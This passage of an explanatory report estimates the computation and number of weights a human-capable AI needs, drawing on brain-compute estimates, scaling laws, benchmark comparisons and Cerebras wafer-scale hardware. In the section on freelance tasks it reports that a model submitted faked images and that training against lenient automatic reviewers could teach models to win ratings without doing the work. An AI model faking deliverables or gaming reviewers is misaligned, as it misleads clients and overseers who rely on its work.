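High energy use also doesn't prove that the brain computes a lot. Byrnes gives the example of a spike travelling down a nerve fibre, which uses energy the whole way only to move one bit. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times k × T of energy, but he doubts that it does the work of even millions of operations. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted also thought the true requirement was far below the limit, mainly because the brain's hardware is nowhere near ideal.

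Carlsmith's last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It has produced two conflicting results, and he has checked neither. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that the brain communicates no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

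| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, Moravec's calculation | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, networks that predict its spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Landauer limit, if the brain performed ordinary 8-bit FLOP | at most 10²¹ |
| Communication, Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less |
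| Communication, AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith relies mostly on the first row. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum may be lower. Carlsmith compares them to studying an old bridge, which may show that 100,000 bricks are plenty for a new one but not whether a better design could use half as many. If he is right about 10¹⁵, hardware is no longer the obstacle, because each chip in Epoch AI's example rack performs ten times that many operations per second at 4 bits.

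### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Byrnes starts from the same multiplication but prefers the low end of each range: 10¹⁴ synapses, closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike per second, and one FLOP per signal. That comes to about 10¹³ FLOP per second. He argues that even this is probably too high, because a computer doesn't have to copy the brain's parts and can run the same procedure in whatever way suits a chip.

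One of his examples is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate the console perfectly in real time on a PC a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so the perfect one needed more than 100 times as much speed. Byrnes would reduce the brain estimate by a factor of about 100 for the same reason, though he says he is giving no justification for the number. In a more extreme example from Carlsmith, someone who didn't understand a V100 and counted one operation per transistor per clock tick would credit it with 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times too many. Counting small parts can therefore badly overstate the computation a machine does, but nobody can say by how much for the brain until it is known which of its details can be left out.

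Byrnes doesn't rely on the reduction and keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 can perform. This limit and his low estimate of how much the brain stores are the basis for his 75% credence that a 2023 gaming PC would be enough. Other people's estimates are much lower or much higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said he wouldn't be surprised if a home computer from 1995 turned out to be enough, after perhaps a century or more of human ingenuity. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after the first such system. That question set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann, and Byrnes suggests that a huge, inefficient model might be the first to pass it.

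He also lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and will compensate with bigger machines. Next are problems nobody has thought of, and then the possibility that he has misjudged memory and synapses are the right thing to count. He thinks it less likely that people will find a needlessly complicated method and fail to notice that only a small part of it is needed. Last, he mentions Cannell's objections, which led him to lower his probabilities slightly.

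The strongest models run on racks of expensive chips, so progress since 2023 looks more like the first of these possibilities than like a brain on a gaming card. This doesn't refute Byrnes's forecast, which is for a system that engineers have spent about three years making more efficient after learning how to build it.

### The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed

Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ signals per second as a reasonable estimate, but argues in a comment on Byrnes's essay that an ordinary chip would need far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to reproduce them. Graphics chips reach their advertised speed only on full grids of numbers. As a full grid, the brain's wiring would have about 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero, and Cannell assumes the chip would update all of them 100 times a second. The total is 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a thousand times the number of signals, because the grid has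 10 times as many entries as the brain has connections, and the chip updates each entry 100 times as often as a connection receives a signal on average.

Carlsmith regards computation wasted on silent synapses as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's abilities require, and cites Cerebras as a company that designs chips to avoid multiplying by zero. Cannell's figure is therefore best read as the computation needed to copy the brain's wiring onto a conventional graphics chip.

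The memory problem Cannell raises is harder to solve through engineering. In the brain, a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch that value from a separate memory. Cannell notes that graphics chips of around 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but read only about 10¹² bytes per second, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. For much of the history of ordinary processors, the ratio was close to 1 to 1.

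To keep such a chip fully occupied, a program has to perform 1,000 operations for every byte it reads. A language model with 8-bit weights performs only two per byte for each token, so with a single request the chip would use 0.2% of its arithmetic speed and spend the rest of its time waiting for memory. Using its full speed would require a batch of 500 requests. The ratio is similar on newer hardware. By its advertised speeds, Epoch AI's example rack can perform 1,250 4-bit operations for every byte it reads.

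Running a single artificial brain is like serving a single request. Cannell estimates that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need to read about 10¹⁴ bytes per second. That is a hundred times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090, so the model would need a hundred cards no matter how fast their arithmetic was. Those cards would hold only 2.4 TB in total, while storing 100 trillion weights at 4 bits each would take more than 2,000 cards.

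Byrnes replies that the system needs to read only what the brain has learned, not every synapse. If that is 10 GB, one card can read all of it 100 times a second. He also doubts that people search their whole memory with every thought. Someone may see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from school, and then recognise the likeness at once. This suggests that most memories stay inactive until something prompts them, so a computer could leave most of its memory unread too.

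The reply is weaker now that Byrnes has raised his limit to 100 GB. A card could read 100 GB only ten times a second, and the data wouldn't fit in its 24 GB of memory. The PC would have to keep most of the data in slower memory, which might work if the knowledge assumed to be dormant really is. Byrnes says he had already allowed for errors of this size, and he has kept his estimate at 75%.

### A trillion-weight model on the same scale

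A dense model with a trillion weights performs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Suppose that thinking at human speed means producing 10 to 15 tokens per second, three to four and a half times the pace of speech, to allow for unspoken thoughts. The model then performs 2 to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. It is about a quarter of Byrnes's limit and 2 to 3% of the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient.

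An RTX 4090 could in theory do this much arithmetic, but it lacks the memory to hold the model. At 4 bits per weight, it would also have to read 5 to 7.5 TB per second, several times its memory bandwidth.

The comparison answers one objection to current AI, that models of this size do far too little arithmetic to match a brain. Continuous learning wouldn't change that, since adjusting the weights would only triple the total. But the range spans a factor of 10,000, so falling inside it is no evidence that a model can do what people do. Operations per second depend on speed as well as ability. Running the same model at the 17,000 tokens per second of Taalas's chip would increase its computation more than a thousandfold, to 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, without making it more capable.

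A system below the range can also be very capable. At 10 to 15 tokens per second, Kimi K3 performs only 2 to 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than Carlsmith's lowest figure for signals through synapses. Byrnes estimates that a chess network with fewer than 50 million weights can beat any human player, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Evolution didn't shape brains for chess, and it had little time to shape them for science or programming, so the brain's computation may be a poor guide to the minimum needed for such work.

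## How many weights AI systems have needed in practice

Existing AI systems offer another way to estimate how many weights a human-capable system needs. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked how much bigger language models would have to be to do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. The largest at the time had around half a trillion weights. Barak assumed for the sake of argument that they lacked only size, and arrived at 10 to 100 trillion weights, which he called an extremely rough estimate.

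One of his reasons was reliability. A model that is right 95% of the time does well on separate questions but has only a 36% chance of completing 20 dependent steps without a mistake, and removing the last few per cent of errors tends to require a disproportionately larger model. Another was memory of past work. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about three pages, while an employee remembers last week and last year. In the standard design, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so 100 times as much text would require 10,000 times as much computation for attention.

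Barak also looked at BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks on which scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. On some tasks, making a model ten times larger raised its score by about 4 points out of 100. At that rate, going from 20 points to 80 would take fifteen tenfold increases. Google's PaLM, with half a trillion weights, had beaten the trend, so he thought solving the whole benchmark would take at least ten times PaLM's size. Finally, he compared models with the brain, which has 100 trillion synapses, though he saw no reason to expect artificial networks to have the same ability per weight as the brain has per synapse.

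### How the estimate has held up

Handling long texts has required much less extra size than Barak feared. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens, 512 times GPT-3's limit, with only 16 times as many weights. In 69 of its 93 layers, it uses a less demanding form of attention, with a small working memory that stays the same size however long the text is. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes these layers and how Cerebras spreads the model over 59 wafers.

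Models have also become better at long tasks. Moonshot AI reports that K3 spent 48 hours designing, optimising and checking a small chip without human help. The chip exists only in simulation, but a run of that length involves far more than 20 steps. Barak's calculation treats every mistake as final, but a model that tests its own work can find and fix many of its mistakes.

Barak was also worried about cost. He expected the cost of training to grow with the square of model size, because bigger models need both more training text and more computation per token. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he estimated $50 billion for 10 trillion weights and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He considered 10,000 tokens per dollar optimistic for running a model with one trillion weights, which would mean about 3,600 tokens per dollar for a model of K3's size. Moonshot AI launched K3 at about 67,000 tokens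 per dollar, but K3 is sparse, and Barak's estimates assumed a dense model.

These developments weaken most of Barak's reasons for expecting 10 trillion weights or more, but they don't refute the estimate. No existing system can replace remote workers across many professions, so his range could still be right for the jobs he had in mind. He also expected that size alone would not be enough. One of his suggestions was to add smaller models, trained by trial and error, to choose among a large model's answers.

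### Choosing a size to fit the training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Researchers compare the options by fitting a formula to many training runs. For dense models it is usually:

loss = e + a ÷ weights^α + b ÷ tokens^β

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. No model can reduce it below the constant e, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms fall as the developer adds weights and training tokens, and the constants a, b, α and β set how quickly.

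Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in the 2022 Chinchilla study. They found that developers should increase weights and training tokens in proportion, with about 20 tokens per weight. Since training computation is proportional to weights times tokens, the best number of weights grows with the square root of the computation budget, so a hundred times more computation calls for ten times more weights.

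By that standard, the biggest models of the time had too many weights for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers moved to smaller models trained on more data. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from Anthropic, had about 400 billion weights, well below the original GPT-4. The guess was based on the model's speed of about 60 tokens per second and its price of $15 per million tokens. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* lists the Chinchilla result among the causes of the decline in size, and says Epoch AI expected the next generation to match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size.

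The Chinchilla rule also does not include the cost of running the model after training. A developer who expects many users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends.

Developers of sparse models have to choose both the total number of weights and the number active for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds terms for sparsity to the formula and fits it to the study's own training runs. At each of five computation budgets, making the model sparser raised the best total number of weights, lowered the best number of active weights and reduced the loss. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent and the University of Macau, finds that the best share of active weights shrinks as the total number of weights grows. Moonshot AI's models don't follow that pattern exactly, since K3 uses 3.7%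 of its weights for each token and the smaller K2 uses 3.2%.

Sparsity may give only a one-time advantage. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, a sparse model starts ahead of a dense one but improves no faster as budgets grow.

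A trillion-weight model can therefore take far less computation to train than that size implied in 2022. A dense model of that size trained by the Chinchilla rule would need 20 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-fortieth as many. It was trained on 15.5 tokens per total weight, close to the Chinchilla ratio, but 484 per active weight. Extrapolating from the number of weights requires knowing whether total or active weights matter for the ability in question.

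### Getting more ability from each weight

AI systems have also needed fewer weights over time to reach a given ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, cites a proposed "densing law", under which ability per weight doubles about every 3.5 months. The paper's example is a 2026 model with 7 billion weights that matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. That tenfold gain in three years is a doubling about every 11 months, much slower than the law predicts. Even this slower rate would cut a requirement of 10 trillion weights to one trillion in three years, if it held for the hardest work as well as for standard tests.

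Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A model that learns by trial and error often gets feedback only on whether its final answer was right. In distillation, the large model can supply a target for every token, so the small model learns more from each example. But the large model has to exist first, so distillation reduces the number of weights needed to run a model with a given ability, but not necessarily the number needed to reach that ability for the first time.

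Better data and designs help too. Moonshot AI says changes to K3's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability.

A model can also make up for missing weights by reasoning for longer before it answers, which saves memory but takes more time and bandwidth. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of nine sets of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, the highest result at the time. The model wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54.

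None of these methods has much improved models' recall of facts. Li asked models obscure questions, such as when a little-known institution was founded, and compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, while models with ten times as many weights scored about 16 percentage points higher. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average. A founding date can't be worked out by reasoning, as the answer to a maths problem can. For sparse models, total weights predicted recall better than active weights did, which suggests that the facts are spread over all the experts.

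*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critical review by two researchers, found serious faults in the first version of Li's study, but the result about newer models held up in every check. The number of weights a system needs therefore depends partly on whether it has to store its knowledge in them. A system that can search the web or a database could need fewer.

### What the open models can do

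The best evidence comes from open models, whose developers publish the weights. Kimi K2.6, which was available by April 2026, has the same dimensions as the K2 that Bai and colleagues described, with 1 trillion total weights, 32 billion of them active. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion total weights, 55 billion of them active. K3 is the largest of the three, and Moonshot AI has published its scores beside those of closed models from Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT). The table shows some of these scores as percentages.

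| Test | Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard questions from many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Computer work through typed commands | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
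| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

K3 is level with the two strongest closed models on science questions, typed commands and web research, and clearly behind at least one of them on the other tests. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Moonshot AI ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards, and the models used different supporting software. Fable 5 also passed some tasks to a fallback, including 35% of those in one coding test, which may have lowered its results.

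In October 2026 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading closed models at 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 had scored 44 (Schock 2026, *Aufholjagd*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes from Moonshot AI's announcement that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more trial-and-error learning on hundreds of kinds of task. If so, training raised the score by 11 points with no increase in the number of weights.

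*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the open models K3.1 Pro and Ergo were 93 and 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Ergo 323, while the leader, Fable 5.2, had 368. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

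Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI's own index shows an average delay of 4 months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a delay of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

Even with the longer delays, a system with about 2.8 trillion weights can now match what the best public system could do some months ago, at least on tests. That ability evidently doesn't need 10 trillion weights, whatever the size of the closed models.

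### Estimates for the closed models

Developers of the leading closed models keep the sizes secret, so outsiders have to infer them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts and checked how often they supplied the correct next word. Larger models memorise such texts better, so he used 19 dense models of known size to set a minimum for models of unknown size. The minimum is 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

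The true sizes may be far higher. When Nikolić tried the method on 16 sparse models of known size, the minimums it gave ranged from 11% to 86% of the real number of weights. For Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, the minimum was 405 billion.

Li's method, which tests models on obscure facts, gives larger figures. A curve fitted to 93 open models puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion weights (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The method also treats declining to answer as not knowing the answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion weights, a small fraction of its estimate for the older Opus 4.6, because the newer model declines more often.

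The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. The two reviewers removed ambiguous questions, corrected the scoring, and got about 1.5 trillion, a figure they did not trust either. Li replied with several alternative analyses, whose estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The published estimates are too uncertain to show whether the best closed models are smaller than K3 or several times larger.

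### Whether any of these systems is human-capable

In some fields, the strongest systems now do things that almost no one can. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026, as did OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades. In software, models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For example, K3 wrote a working compiler for graphics chips from scratch, and on some tasks the compiled code ran faster than code from an established compiler.

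Results on ordinary paid work are much weaker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and that human reviewers compare each result with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both the company's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

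The rise reflects changes to the test as well as better models. By July the test's organisers had added a second AI agent, which inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. Some failures involved dishonesty. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, and only a reviewer who opened the 3D file could see that the geometry didn't match them.

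In a test closer to employment, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI ability, met the organisation's standard for its employees.

A randomly chosen adult would probably fail most of the 240 projects, since few people could produce acceptable architecture, animation and audio, so Fable 5.2's 41.3% doesn't show that it is less capable than a person. But employers can usually rely on a professional in one field, and they can't yet rely on these systems in the same way. No current system is human-capable by Barak's standard, which is the work of an above-average employee across many remote jobs, though several are human-capable in parts of mathematics and programming.

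### Training, size or design

Models with a trillion weights or more may already be large enough and lack only the right training. The clearest evidence is that K3.1 Pro scored a quarter higher than K3 with apparently the same number of weights. The idea also fits the estimates based on what people remember, most of which are below a trillion weights. Its weak point is that trial-and-error training works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, and it is harder to check whether an animation would satisfy a client. According to 新智元, automatic reviewers overrated GPT-5.5's freelance work almost threefold, so training against such a reviewer could teach a model to get high ratings without doing the job.

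Others would expect that fixing the remaining failures will take more weights. In the scaling experiments, loss kept falling as total weights increased, and factual recall still depends on size. Unusual projects require knowledge that rarely appears in training text, and a model may fail to look up what it lacks. But developers rarely change size alone. K3 has almost three times as many weights as K2, but it also has a new design and new training data, so its better results don't show what the extra weights contributed. The scaling experiments do separate these factors, but they measure how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into the share of freelance projects it would complete.

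A different design might need far fewer weights than any current model. Byrnes holds a similar view, expecting human-level AI to come from an algorithm that learns more as the brain does. Current models learn inefficiently. A person who listened to speech for eight hours a day for 20 years would hear about 700 million tokens, while K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, over 20,000 times as many. Barak suspected that neural networks use this much data to compensate for weaker reasoning, and that the data in turn increases the size they need. If that is right, a system that reasoned better and looked facts up could be much smaller. The falling number of weights needed for a given ability also suggests this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because small models often learned their skills from larger ones. Nobody has built a small model that matches the best large ones at long and varied work.

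## What a wafer-scale chip is and what limits it

Models with a trillion weights usually run on racks of separate chips, which spend much of their time fetching weights from memory and exchanging results over cables. Cerebras tries to avoid both delays by putting the arithmetic and memory on one very large piece of silicon. Its chips read their memory thousands of times faster than graphics chips do, but each has so little memory that storing a trillion weights takes at least a dozen chips, even at 4 bits per weight.

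### How chips come off a wafer

Chipmakers build processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and prints that pattern on a small rectangle of the wafer. It repeats this, one rectangle at a time, until it has covered the wafer. The machine's optics can project a sharp image over at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Ordinary chips can't be larger than that, because the wires in each rectangle stop at its edge. The manufacturer leaves narrow strips called scribe lines between the rectangles and later cuts along them to separate the chips. Nvidia's H100, at 814 mm², is close to this size limit, and one wafer has room for 72 of them.

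Cerebras prints 84 identical rectangles on a wafer in a 12 by 7 grid and leaves them joined. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that the company runs wires across the scribe lines to connect each rectangle to its neighbours. The finished processor is a 215 mm square with an area of 46,225 mm². Each rectangle is about 550 mm², well under the limit for one exposure, so Cerebras can use the same lithography machines as other chipmakers.

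The company's current design, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), has 900,000 working cores, which are small processors that each have 48 kilobytes of their own memory. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) explains that each core can send short messages only to the four cores next to it, so data for a distant core has to pass through the cores in between. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, by a team that writes software for these chips, estimates that reading a distant core's memory can take about 1,000 times as long as reading a core's own. Programmers therefore have to place each piece of a model close to where the chip will use it.

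### Defects and spare cores

Every wafer has some manufacturing defects. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a reported rate of about one defect per 1,000 mm², which gives about 46 on a chip of this size. If a single defect ruined the chip, only about one wafer in 10²⁰ would work, assuming defects fall at random.

Cerebras works around manufacturing defects by putting 970,000 cores on each chip and using 900,000. When tests find a faulty core, the chip's connections route around it and a spare takes over. Each core is only about 0.05 mm², so 46 defects in 46 different cores would disable little more than 2 mm². Nvidia uses the same method with larger cores. An H100 has 144 cores, of which 132 are active, and by Cerebras's estimate a defect disables about 6 mm². Both companies use just over 90% of the cores they make.

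The 70,000 spares outnumber the expected defects by about 1,500 to 1, so isolated defects can't be the only reason for them. Cerebras acknowledges that its calculation is simplified and that defects sometimes cluster. Some of the spares probably also replace healthy cores that the rerouting cuts off.

According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras orders custom masks for each batch of wafers, so that the upper layers of wiring avoid that batch's faulty areas. This step is expensive, and Cerebras's article leaves it out. It makes nearly every wafer usable. Software can treat the cores as a complete grid, and programmers don't need to know where the defects are.

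### The WSE-3 and the WSE-3 Turbo

Cerebras introduced the WSE-3 in March 2024 and a faster version, the WSE-3 Turbo, in August 2026. It sells the Turbo in a three-chip rack called the CS-4 and planned to ship the first racks that quarter (Cerebras, 2026). A petabyte (PB) in the table is 1,000 TB, and a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
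| Wafers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cores in use | 900,000 | 900,000 | 2.7 million |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Advertised speed, 16-bit | 125 petaFLOP/s | 250 petaFLOP/s | 750 petaFLOP/s |
| Estimated dense speed, 16-bit | 15.6 petaFLOP/s | about 31 petaFLOP/s | about 94 petaFLOP/s |
| Links off the wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Estimated power | 23 to 27 kW | 42 to 45 kW | 125 to 135 kW |

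The Turbo is the same silicon running at a higher clock speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate by the technology site The Register that the clock speed rose from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz. That doubles everything that depends on clock speed, but it doesn't add memory.

Cerebras has not published the Turbo's power consumption. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers about 54 kW per wafer from Cerebras's statement that it delivers twice as much power as before. Three such wafers would draw 162 kW, but *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates 125 to 135 kW for the whole rack. The lower figures in the table are that rack estimate divided by three.

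### Advertised and dense speed

The 125 petaFLOP/s that Cerebras advertises for the WSE-3 depends on an assumption about zeros. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so the cores can skip those multiplications, and Cerebras counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Its figure assumes that seven out of every eight numbers are zero. With no zeros to skip, the speed is:

125 petaFLOP/s ÷ 8 ≈ 15.6 petaFLOP/s

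Engineers call these the sparse and dense speeds. The dense speed is the relevant one for a model such as Kimi K2, because few of a model's active weights are exactly zero unless the developer has trained it that way. Having many zero weights is unrelated to the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cerebras has not disclosed a dense figure for the WSE-3, but the design of the cores allows a rough estimate. Each core handles eight 16-bit numbers at a time, according to Lockwood, an engineer who keeps technical notes on supercomputers. If each core can do a multiplication and an addition on all eight in one clock cycle, 900,000 cores perform 14.4 million operations per cycle. That gives 15.6 petaFLOP/s at a clock speed of about 1.1 gigahertz, or 20 petaFLOP/s at the 1.4 gigahertz that The Register reports. Both estimates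 are a small fraction of the advertised speed.

The Turbo's 250 petaFLOP/s is also a speed for sparse 16-bit arithmetic, according to a footnote to the specifications in StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. Its dense speed seems more likely to be about 31 petaFLOP/s than the 25 given by The Next Web, because a Turbo is a WSE-3 at twice the clock speed, and the WSE-3's dense speed is 15.6. A dense speed of 25 would mean a sparse-to-dense ratio of ten to one. Cerebras did use that ratio for its previous chip, the WSE-2, which it advertised at 75 petaFLOP/s and which has a dense speed of 7.5, according to Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*.

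Comparisons with other chips depend heavily on which figure is used. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) advertises the Turbo as having 56 times the compute of Nvidia's B300, without mentioning sparsity. The B300 performs 13.5 petaFLOP/s on dense 4-bit arithmetic, and the Turbo is only a little over twice as fast on dense 16-bit arithmetic. This comparison favours Nvidia, since 4-bit arithmetic is easier, but Xie and colleagues think it is the most realistic one available because most companies are moving to 4-bit arithmetic for running models.

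### Fast memory that holds little

The main advantage of a wafer-scale chip comes from its memory, which is SRAM. SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors, right beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge controlled by a single transistor. DRAM therefore fits far more bits into the same area, and manufacturers can stack a dozen layers of it. But the stacks sit next to the processor, and all their data has to pass through a limited number of wires. On a wafer-scale chip, 900,000 cores can all read their own memory at once, from a fraction of a millimetre away.

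SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. At six transistors per bit, the WSE-3's 44 GB needs about 2.1 trillion transistors, roughly half of the chip's four trillion. One stack of HBM holds 36 GB, nearly as much as the entire wafer. A current graphics chip is packaged with eight stacks, or 288 GB, 6.5 times the wafer's capacity.

The difference in bandwidth is much larger and favors the wafer. Each chip in Epoch AI's example rack reads 8 TB per second, while a WSE-3 reads 21,000 TB per second, about 2,600 times as much. One wafer has 36 times the bandwidth of the whole rack, but the rack has 300 times the wafer's memory. A WSE-3 could in theory read everything it stores in two millionths of a second, while a graphics chip with 288 GB would need 36 thousandths of a second at 8 TB per second.

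This changes how many users a chip needs to keep it busy. By the formula for the best batch, Epoch AI's rack needs about 310 requests. For a WSE-3 with 16-bit weights, the same formula gives:

2 bytes × 15.6 petaFLOP/s ÷ (2 × 21 PB/s) ≈ 0.74

The result is less than one, so the wafer can in principle use its full arithmetic speed for a single user.

Real systems get only a small part of this advantage. The SIGOPS article describes WaferLLM, software that ran a model with 8 billion weights on a WSE-2 at 2,700 tokens per second. That was about ten times as fast as a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which are made with the same generation of technology and produced 260 tokens per second. At 16 bits per weight, a WSE-2 has enough bandwidth to read the whole model in less than a millionth of a second, but each token took about 370 millionths. Most of that time must have gone to something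 other than reading weights, most likely passing results between cores. Similarly, Cerebras claims that the Turbo has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's new Rubin chip, but that it writes tokens only up to 30 times as fast as graphics chips.

### Why the next wafer won't hold much more

For decades, chipmakers fit more memory on a chip by making transistors smaller. Cerebras benefited from this at first, going from 18 GB of SRAM on its first wafer to 40 GB on its second. The third has 44 GB, only 10% more, although it has about 50% more transistors.

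SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking, partly because its cells depend on closely matched transistors. A cell holds its bit by balancing two halves of a circuit against each other, and small random differences between the halves can make it lose the bit. These differences matter more as transistors shrink. Designers had also already packed SRAM cells about as tightly as they could, which left fewer ways to save space than in other circuits. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells in TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process are no smaller than in the 5-nanometre process used for the WSE-3, and they expect no real improvement from later processes.

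Cerebras can't make the chip bigger, because it already fills the wafer. With today's flat design, the company could add memory only by giving up area it now uses for arithmetic.

### Power and heat

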